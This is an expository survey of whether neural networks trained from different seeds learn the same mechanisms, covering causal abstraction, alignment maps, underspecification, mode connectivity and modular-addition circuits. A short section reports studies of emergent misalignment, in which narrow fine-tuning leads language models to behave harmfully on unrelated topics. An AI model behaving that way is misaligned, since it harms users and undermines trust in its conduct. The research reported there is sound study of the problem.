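The network with the split unit passes if we match the excess to both halves together. The midpoint network fails because its unit ReLU(b − a) contributes only half its value and its starting point is 4 instead of 3. It does pass when we test it against its own algorithm, which adds half the distance to the midpoint. With the donor's half-distance of 4, this algorithm gives 4 + 4 = 8, and the network also gives 8 when we overwrite both its hidden units. This test groups the three networks correctly, whereas deleting a single unit did not.

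But the result depends on requiring each variable to have a separate set of units. Most researchers have dropped this requirement because networks often spread information over many units. They first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, called the alignment map, and then look for the variables in the transformed values. They usually allow only linear maps.

A linear map is enough to find the first algorithm in the midpoint network. Write s for the midpoint that the direct path supplies, p for ReLU(a − b) and q for ReLU(b − a). The network outputs s + (p + q)/2. Now define

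a* = s + (p − q)/2.

On any real input a* equals a, because p − q = a − b. Substituting it into the output gives

s + (p + q)/2 = a* + q.

In these terms, the midpoint network starts from a and adds the excess of b over a. To insert the donor's excess, we raise q from 2 to 8 and s from 4 to 7, which keeps a* at 3. The output is then 7 + 4 = 11, the same as the first algorithm would give. The midpoint network therefore implements both algorithms if we allow linear maps.

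The reverse does not hold. For the inputs (5, 3) and (5, 1), the first network's direct path supplies 5 and its hidden unit is 0. The midpoints are 4 and 3, but the network's state is the same in both cases, so no map can recover them, however complicated it is. (This counts only what the direct path contributes to the output. If we also count the raw inputs as part of the state, the first network realizes both algorithms too.)

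### The triviality objection

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network realizes every algorithm for its task, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that each layer maps different inputs to different states. The hidden layer of the first max network does not do this, but in a large network with real-valued activations, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same state.

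A sufficiently flexible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can compute the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the map can compute any variable the algorithm needs from that pattern. When researchers swap in a variable's value from another input, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

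Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. They fitted flexible maps to Pythia models with random weights and reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent on indirect-object identification. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On another task, earlier researchers had found that some algorithms were easier to locate in a network's first layer than in later ones. This pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more flexible maps.

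One reply is to keep the maps linear, as most researchers do. This makes it harder for random networks to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Linear maps don't guarantee a unique algorithm either, as the midpoint network shows. Méloux and colleagues matched their XOR network to two algorithms even though they only grouped units and divided the units' activations into ranges.

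Researchers can also take the complexity of the map into account. As the Pythia models trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training had moved some of the computation from the map into the network. A match with a simple map would then be stronger evidence than one with a complicated map. Sutter and colleagues accept that accuracy and complexity trade off but see no principled way to balance them. Comparing two seeds may not require an exact balance, since researchers can fix one class of maps in advance, use it for both models, and check that it fails on untrained ones.

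Méloux and colleagues discuss a looser standard, under which an explanation only has to let researchers predict and control what the network does. Several explanations can meet this standard, much as two formulations of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The standard is reasonable for studying one network, but it doesn't help decide whether two networks share a mechanism, because each may have many good explanations and the two sets may overlap only in part. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want a unique explanation, such as requiring it to account for the components it leaves out.

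### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know either network's algorithm. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test approximates this as follows:

1. In each model, find the components that don't matter for the task. Change or delete some of them to make variants that should still work in the same way.
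2. Measure how well a linear function can translate one model's internal activations into another's, and the reverse.
3. Check whether a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of the same model than to a variant of the second model. Do the same from the second model's side.
4. Repeat this n times and count how often the variant from the same model was at least as close. Call this count s.

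The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round makes two comparisons. If the models are indistinguishable, the variant from the same model should win about half of the comparisons, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If that variant always wins, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to tell whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count. They built a transformer for each algorithm, then generated 100 networks per algorithm with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely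 related the algorithms were.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to two GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

The experiment with the lists is good evidence that the test can identify algorithms. The experiment with language models is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and architecture, and either could affect their activations without changing the algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing unimportant parts of one trained model, so all its variants keep the same important weights. A model retrained from another seed could use the same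 algorithm and still differ more than any of these variants do, and the test would then wrongly indicate different mechanisms. The test also requires knowing which components are unimportant, so its results are affected by the instability of the methods for finding circuits.

Under the distance in the second step, the first max network and its split version translate into each other perfectly. The midpoint network translates into the first because a* and q supply everything the first one contains. The first doesn't translate back because it loses b whenever a is larger.

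### How finely to describe a mechanism

Sun and Toneva say "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because their definition depends on a chosen level of abstraction. They write that without such a choice, the definition of equivalence has pathological results. Philosophers have had the same problem with multiple realization, which requires two different mechanisms for one function. Whether we count one function or two, and one mechanism or two, depends on how finely we describe them.

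William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that many claims of multiple realization describe the function coarsely and the mechanism finely. A standard example was that humans and octopuses both feel hunger although their brains are very different. "Hunger" is a coarse description, since the two animals look for food and eat in different ways. If we describe their brains just as coarsely, the brains may have something in common, and if we describe their hunger as finely as their brains, it may not be the same state. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different individuals and species.

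This objection applies to many comparisons of language models, which describe behavior coarsely ("both models are 99 percent accurate") but describe mechanisms in fine detail, as lists of attention heads. Before concluding that two models produce the same behavior through different mechanisms, researchers should check whether the models also give the same probabilities and make the same errors.

Li and Subramani found that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the level of description, even within one model. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task. When the circuits consisted of heads and feedforward blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 3.9 percent when they consisted of single neurons. But a description can be so coarse that it fits almost any two mechanisms, and the coarse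 circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With the same scoring method, deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks which parts of a claim about one model could also be true of another. His example is a hypothetical paper reporting two heads for noun phrases in Pythia-14m, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The heads' function could carry over to another model, and perhaps also their layer or the time in training when they appear, but their numbers could not. Trott puts function first. One way to test whether two circuits share a function is to remove each from its model and compare how behavior changes. Researchers must remove corresponding parts, or two copies of one algorithm can look different, as happened with the max network with the split unit.

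Lawrence Shapiro proposed in *Multiple Realizations* (2000) that a difference between mechanisms matters only if it affects how they perform their function. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because color plays no part in pulling corks. The same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one if both are rigid enough. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two wings are different realizations, because they pull the cork in different ways.

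By Shapiro's rule, reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its mechanism, just as changing a corkscrew's color doesn't change how it works. Splitting a unit into two halves doesn't change the mechanism either, as long as the network's function is only to output the larger number. If the function also includes withstanding the loss of a unit, the split does matter, because after such a loss the split network keeps half of its correction and the original keeps none. The dispute over whether modular-addition networks share one algorithm similarly arises because one side compares general templates and the other compares how networks carry them out.

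The midpoint network is a harder case. It gives the same output as the first network for every input, so we can't use Bechtel and Mundale's objection to explain away their difference by describing their behavior more finely. We can still count the two mechanisms as one by describing both coarsely, as a linear first guess plus a correction. Shapiro's rule favors counting two, because the first network corrects a and the midpoint network corrects the midpoint. Someone could reply that the linear map turns the midpoint network's steps into the first network's steps.

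But the map works in only one direction, which affects what later layers can compute. A later layer could compute the smaller of the two numbers from the midpoint network's state by subtracting half the distance from the midpoint, as s − (p + q)/2. No later layer could compute the smaller number from the first network's state, which is the same for (5, 3) and (5, 1).

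## Runs that agree on the test set and differ on new inputs

Testing two networks reveals a difference in mechanism only if the test includes an input on which their outputs differ. The two max networks give the same output on every input. The two XOR networks agree on the four pairs of zeros and ones but differ on some other inputs.

Two modular-addition networks that answer every possible pair correctly agree on every input, even if one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses the Pizza algorithm. Their answers may still differ after someone deletes a frequency. Networks that are correct only on their training pairs, as Nanda and colleagues' main network was early in training, can disagree on the other pairs.

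Researchers can test a language model on only a sample of possible inputs. They usually collect this sample the same way as the training data, and two mechanisms that agree on such data may differ on other inputs.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started with the same pretrained weights. The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

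Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test for MNLI, the data set used for training. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 72 percent, so they shared more than half of their mistakes.

The team then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under this assumption, "The baker was thanked by the judge" implies "The judge thanked the baker", which is correct, but "The judge thanked the baker" also implies "The baker thanked the judge", which is wrong.

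| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Of these: sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Of these: passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

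A run that always used the shortcut would score 0 percent on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50 percent. The seed mattered for only some of the unusual sentences. All runs failed on the passives, and the runs were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS.

A standard test can miss such a difference. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on 1 percent of test examples. If one run always uses the shortcut and another never does, but they otherwise answer alike, their scores differ by at most 1 percentage point.

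McCoy and colleagues compared only answers, so their results don't show which internal steps differ. A network that scores 66 percent is also far from reliable at telling subjects from objects. They describe an earlier experiment with a clearer split between rules. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained small networks on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Some types of network followed the same rule in every run, while in other types, some runs strongly favored one rule and some the other.

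### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data that favors a shortcut, which every run should learn and which should make them all fail in the same way. When the data don't favor one rule over another, the rule a run learns depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed, so the runs fail in different ways.

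Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1. The share of people infected at the peak is

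1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which is 30 percent for β = 0.3 and D = 10 but only 1.5 percent for β = 1.2 and D = 1. Someone who fits the model to early data by gradual adjustment will get one forecast or the other depending on the starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, 0.3 points on images with altered brightness, and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, two classifiers disagreed 51 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent on the ordinary test. However, accuracy on these photographs was only 26 percent, and models that are usually wrong can disagree by giving different wrong answers, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

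The team also fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in retinal images, again changing only the random starting weights. They then checked how closely the predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease. Two of the models gave nearly identical results on each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different results on a fifth type that neither had seen.

They also trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, using five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. Every model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the models relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

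### The path test

These experiments work only if someone thinks of the right unusual inputs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the weights and ordinary test data could reveal which runs will behave differently elsewhere. Their test has four steps:

1. Take the weights θ_A and θ_B of two trained networks.
2. Blend them into new networks with the weights αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, moving α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
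3. Measure the loss L of each blend on ordinary test examples.
4. Find the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two original losses.

This amount is the barrier:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the blend halfway between them has the highest loss, 0.7, the barrier is 0.3. Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks using the largest barrier on any stretch of the path.

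They applied this to McCoy and colleagues' 100 models and found two clusters, with low barriers on paths within each cluster and high barriers on paths between them. On sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6 percent, and the best reached about 16 percent. The larger cluster averaged 30.1 percent. On the standard test, the two clusters averaged 83.9 and 84.4 percent.

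Even the models in the larger cluster did worse than guessing on these sentences, so they had not mastered the grammar. Juneja and colleagues describe them as aware of syntax because these models tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it, which requires recognizing clauses. Models in the smaller cluster tended to avoid this mistake, probably because they treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The clusters therefore differ in strategy as well as quality.

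The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Models that detect duplicate questions also formed two clusters, but the clusters' average scores on the diagnostic test were 0.436 and 0.424, so they hardly differed in strategy. Among 48 models that judge whether sentences are grammatical, one model accounted for all the large barriers. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

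### What a barrier shows

Two networks can work the same way and still have a barrier between them. For example, two copies of the XOR network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) might differ only in the order of their hidden units. The first unit's incoming weights are then (1, −1) in one copy and (−1, 1) in the other, and the second unit's are the reverse. Halfway along the path between the copies, all incoming weights are zero, so the blended network outputs 0 for every input and gets half of the XOR cases wrong. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's before blending removes the barrier.

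*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight paths of low loss usually require networks to share an early part of their training or to have their units matched. Juneja and colleagues' models all started from the same pretrained weights. The team also looked for a better matching of units and found none, but could not rule one out.

The absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks share an algorithm either. The max networks make this clear. Give the first one a spare unit ReLU(a − b) with an outgoing weight of zero, which changes nothing. The blend halfway between it and the midpoint network then computes

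¾a + ¼b + ¾ReLU(b − a) + ¼ReLU(a − b).

For a = 3 and b = 5 this is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. Every blend on the path returns the larger number for every pair, so neither the path test nor any test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two algorithms.

Two networks with no barrier between them can also behave differently on new data. Suppose two properties x and y are equal in every training example, and one network outputs x while the other outputs y. Every blend αx + (1 − α)y is correct on the training data, but for a new input with x = 1 and y = 0, the original networks output 1 and 0.

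Curved paths are even less informative, because some continuous path of low loss connects any two good solutions if the networks have enough spare weights (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, 2022). Juneja and colleagues found such a path between their clusters, and along it the loss on the word-overlap sentences rose sharply while the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the more general point that networks along these paths make different predictions.

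Lubana and colleagues studied the straight-path test on image classifiers. They added a small box to each picture, in a place that depended on the picture's category, so a network could identify the category from either the object or the box. They found barriers between networks trained with boxes and networks trained without them, even after matching the networks' units. They state in the abstract that a barrier implies different mechanisms, but in the main text they present this as a conjecture and prove it only for a simplified network. They don't claim that different mechanisms always produce a barrier.

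"Mechanism" also has a narrower meaning in their paper. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both keep the same loss under the same changes to the input, such as moving the box. The max networks are similar by this definition because their outputs match on every input. The definition covers only differences that could affect behavior.

Lubana and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning networks that had learned to rely on the box, both using 2,500 pictures without boxes. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The other pushed the weights away from those of the original network until a barrier separated the two networks, and trained the new network to represent pictures with and without boxes similarly.

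| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on pictures without boxes, but moving or keeping the box shows that only one still relies on it. The networks differ in training method, not random seed. The result also supports the conjecture only modestly, because the second method directly trained the network to ignore the box.

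### Seeds in newer language models

Recent studies of pretraining find that most runs with different seeds behave alike on ordinary tests. In *PolyPythias* (2025), the fifty Pythia runs had generally consistent accuracy on standard benchmarks within each model size. The only two outliers were runs with 410 million parameters whose loss had suddenly spiked during training.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions rapidly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. Larger models reconverged faster. Predictions also converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones, so models that agree on ordinary text may differ more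 in rare cases.

Grammatical learning is also mostly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. It gives each seed a learning score based on how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.160. A few phenomena varied more, including one marker of the subject in a subordinate clause, which had an average gap of 0.177. These phenomena also tended to have low accuracy, so the seeds differed most on rules that the models had only partly learned.

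Runs can differ more sharply in whether they gain a new ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a group that did well and a group that did badly, so the average score may not match any actual run. A researcher who trains one model of each size may also see an ability appear suddenly just because the next model happened to land in the better group.

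The largest spread is in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, with 83 points between the best and worst seeds. For comparison, the paper cites a gap of 0.5 points in ordinary accuracy across 50 seeds of an image classifier. Some of the variation may come from differences in how hard the networks are to analyze, since a proof can fail even when no small change would alter the answer.

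### Misaligned conduct after fine-tuning

Differences between seeds would matter more if they affected whether a model behaves harmfully, as they might in emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning leads to bad behavior on unrelated topics. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models with several seeds. Only 2 of the 12 became misaligned consistently across seeds. The other 10 could include models that never became misaligned as well as models that did so with some seeds, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the seed matters.

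Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence that broad misalignment is hard to avoid by chance. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, and none of their strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Changing the seed might have a different effect from changing the schedule.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. This finding doesn't show whether two seeds of the same model would differ like this.

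### Tests that tell the differences apart

Only some differences in mechanism lead to different behavior on new inputs. Two networks that rely on different properties of the input, such as word order and word overlap, will give different outputs when those properties point to different answers. But if two networks compute the same function by different steps, as the max networks do, their outputs will always match, so only intervening on their activations can reveal the difference.

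To find out which case they have, researchers need to work out what each mechanism would do and look for inputs on which the mechanisms would give different outputs. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests. Some tests score groups within the data separately, such as patients with different skin types, and others use data from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera. Contrastive tests are the most specific. They change one property of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, a test might swap the subject and object of a sentence, which changes the roles of the words but not the words themselves.

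The test needs several seeds and enough inputs, because some seeds score well by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Across seeds, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data of the same kind. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of its variation was real. Checking whether the same seeds do well on a second set of inputs helps separate real differences from luck.

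Two runs that pass a stress test equally well may still differ on a property the test didn't vary. The path test can help when nobody knows which property to vary. Juneja and colleagues identified the 12 models in the smaller cluster without using any HANS sentences, and barriers calculated from the training data also predicted performance on HANS. Among the duplicate-question models, those near the center of a cluster stayed in it as training continued. When runs share a starting point, researchers could therefore use barriers early in training to choose which ones to test further.

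## What decides which mechanism a training run finds

A training run starts from random weights and ends at one of many sets of weights that perform well. The starting weights, the training objective and the structure of the task all influence which set it reaches. Researchers have traced each of these influences separately in modular addition.

### Starting weights

A hidden unit in a modular-addition network has one incoming weight for each of the p numbers. Any list of p numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves of different frequencies, so a unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. After training, they usually contain only one. In their study of modular addition, He and colleagues worked out how one frequency comes to dominate.

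For each frequency, the unit has an incoming wave with phase φ and an outgoing wave with phase ψ. In a finished unit the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one, as in Yip and colleagues' networks. At the start the phases are random, and the misalignment is

D = 2φ − ψ.

A frequency's magnitude grows at a rate that depends on cos D, and its phases turn toward alignment at a speed that depends on sin D. A frequency with D near zero therefore grows immediately, while one with D near 180° shrinks until its phases have turned far enough for it to grow.

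Larger frequencies also grow faster. Take units that square their input, and suppose that the phases are aligned and the incoming and outgoing waves grow in proportion. A frequency that starts with magnitude m₀ then follows, in suitable units of time,

m(t) = m₀ / (1 − m₀t).

If two frequencies start at 1 and 0.8, they reach 10 and 2.9 at t = 0.9, and 100 and 3.8 at t = 0.99. The first starts 25 percent larger than the second and becomes 26 times as large. The formula holds only while the network's outputs are still small, but by the time it stops holding, the first frequency already dominates.

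He and colleagues tracked this competition among frequencies in a network with p = 23 and 512 units. In the unit they plotted, the frequency that came to dominate started with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. When they varied both starting values and trained for the same time in each case, the frequencies that started larger and better aligned ended up larger. Their main proofs cover squaring units with small starting weights, although the trained networks used ReLU. To justify the substitution, they replaced ReLU in a trained network. With x² it still answered every pair correctly, but with x it got only 4 percent right, about the same as guessing.

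All 11 possible frequencies survived somewhere among the 512 units, so the starting weights decided only which unit carried which frequency. Yip and colleagues' networks also had 512 units, with p = 59 and 29 possible frequencies. If each unit had been equally likely to end up with any of the 29, independently of the others, the probability of even one frequency going missing would be less than one in a million. Yet most of those networks kept only three to five. A race within each unit can't explain this, so something must have led different units to the same few frequencies.

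### Pressure from the objective

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, ask which weights the training objective favors, regardless of where training starts. A network's margin is the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one, for the input where this lead is smallest. Since larger weights inflate every logit, Morwani and colleagues compare networks at a fixed total weight size:

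margin = min over inputs of (right logit − highest wrong logit), with ‖weights‖ = 1.

An earlier theorem shows that if training includes a very weak penalty on large weights and finds the best possible solution, that solution's margin is close to the largest possible.

Morwani and colleagues then worked out which networks have the largest margin at modular addition. They considered networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units, or 280 for p = 71. In every network of this kind that has the largest margin, each unit has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Weights that don't use single frequencies can also give the right answer for every pair, but their margin is smaller. For other groups, the same method leads to the irreducible representations that Chughtai and colleagues found in their networks.

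The theorem explains why so many seeds end up with single-frequency units. It predicts that every frequency appears, which is true of He and colleagues' network but not of the transformers that keep only a few. It also doesn't predict which few a run will keep, because it treats all frequencies alike. And it describes the best solution for the complete set of pairs, whereas a real run may end at a different solution.

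Part of the mismatch may come from how Morwani and colleagues measure weight size. They add up the cubes of the units' weight sizes, while ordinary weight decay adds up squares. Suppose m frequencies each supply 1/m of the right answer's logit. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, each contribution is a product of two layers' weights. Each layer's weights then scale as (1/m)^½, and the total penalty is m · (1/m) = 1, however many frequencies there are. A learned embedding adds a third factor, and the total becomes

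m · (1/m)^⅔ = m^⅓.

Spreading the same logit over 29 frequencies instead of five now costs 80 percent more.

This could explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks used only a handful of frequencies, instead of all 29, when the team added a learned embedding or a second hidden layer, since either addition supplies a third factor. But the calculation is not a proof, because it leaves out the larger margin that extra frequencies bring.

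### Structure in the task

Neither account explains why the numbers should lie on a circle. Classification networks often place their K categories equally far apart instead, a pattern called neural collapse. This arrangement takes K − 1 dimensions, so addition mod 97 would need 96, while a circle needs two.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain the circle in three steps:

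1. The output weights organize before the embeddings, because they get a stronger training signal. Once they lie in a plane, the loss is lowest when the answers are equally spaced around a circle.
2. The training signal reaches the embeddings through the output weights, so it can move them only within a matching plane. Weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it.
3. Within the plane, the sum of the embeddings of a and b has to point toward the answer a + b. If all embeddings have the same length, the best arrangement is an equally spaced circle of a single frequency.

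The third step does not determine the frequency, since any whole number from 1 to p − 1 works equally well. On this account, the task determines the shape, but the frequency can vary from seed to seed.

Tan and colleagues explain why training would favor the circle over an equally distant arrangement in 96 dimensions by comparing their losses and weight sizes. For 97 answers, the circle's loss is higher by about 0.24, but its weights have a size of 13.9 by the measure that corresponds to weight decay, compared with 96.5 for the other arrangement. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty if the penalty is stronger than about 0.003. As the number of answers grows, the extra loss stays about the same while the difference in weight size grows, so a weaker penalty is enough to favor the circle.

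The numbers in this example are less convincing than the principle. The right answer gets a probability of only about 2.2 percent on the circle and 2.8 percent in 96 dimensions, so neither arrangement resembles a fully trained network. On a single circle of 97 numbers, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998 times as much as the right one. A network that gives the right answer a high probability would need much larger weights, which could change how the two arrangements compare.

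Tan and colleagues also start from output weights that already lie in one plane. Most of the networks that other researchers have analyzed use several circles. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers.

### Variation in recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, varied one possible cause at a time and measured how much networks trained from different random seeds differed. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, typically 50 per condition, on four tasks from neuroscience. The networks had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a sine wave of a given frequency, or track position from speed and direction. They trained all networks on a given task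 to a similar error.

They measured variation at three levels:

- For behavior, they doubled the length of the sequences (or the delay between the pulses) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule A that predicts its next internal state from recent ones. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.
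- For weights, they reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

| What increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Network size | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Regularization | Fell | Fell | Fell |

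Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. On harder tasks, separately trained networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights, so comparing only their weights would miss the growing similarity in dynamics. The weights also moved farther from their random starting values, which probably helps explain why they differed more between networks.

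Feature learning is the degree to which training changes a network's internal features from their random starting state. Networks with strong feature learning had more similar dynamics than networks that kept their random features, but they behaved less alike on sequences longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the differences on longer sequences.

The effect of size depends on holding feature learning constant, as Huang and colleagues did when they changed the width. Wider networks normally do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics vary more. The regularization in the last row penalized either the number of independent patterns in the weights or the number of nonzero weights. Both penalties leave less room for features the task doesn't need.

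### Whether harder tasks leave fewer mechanisms

Huang and colleagues present their results as support for the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins (2021) argue for in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle is that the harder a task is, the smaller and less varied the set of networks that can do it. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background. Two systems that succeed at the harder task, such as an image classifier and a primate's visual system, are therefore more likely to work in similar ways.

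Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but only its first half, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, is true by definition. They define the harder task as the one whose solutions are a subset of the easier task's. The remaining solutions aren't necessarily more alike. If the harder task rules out the solutions in the middle and leaves those at the extremes, the average pair is less alike.

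The principle also concerns the solutions that exist, but a training run finds only some of them. Cao and Yamins remark that a smaller network is more constrained because fewer solutions fit into it, whereas Huang and colleagues found that larger networks varied less. Both can be right if a larger network could implement more mechanisms but training settles more reliably on the same few.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that training leaves some working mechanisms unused. The method trains one network, then trains another with a penalty for activity that a linear function could predict from the first network's activity, and so on. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of stable states. They also did better in some difficult conditions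 outside the training data. When ordinary runs find the same mechanism for such a task, it is partly because training is more likely to find that mechanism than others that would also work.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network must use there to succeed. Suppose that a linear function translates one network's activations into the other's at two neighboring layers. Then single units must match too, up to order and scale:

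share of matched units ≥ m / (number of units in the layer).

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80 percent of the units have a counterpart. A second theorem shows that if two minimal solutions to a hard task are linearly equivalent at the last layer, they are also equivalent at the earlier layers.

These results don't apply to the networks a + ReLU(b − a) and "midpoint plus half the distance", because the midpoint network uses two ReLU units where one is enough. Trained networks usually have spare units too, so it is unclear how close they come to meeting the theorems' conditions.

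Even a perfect match leaves some differences. Compare the first max network with

b + ReLU(a − b).

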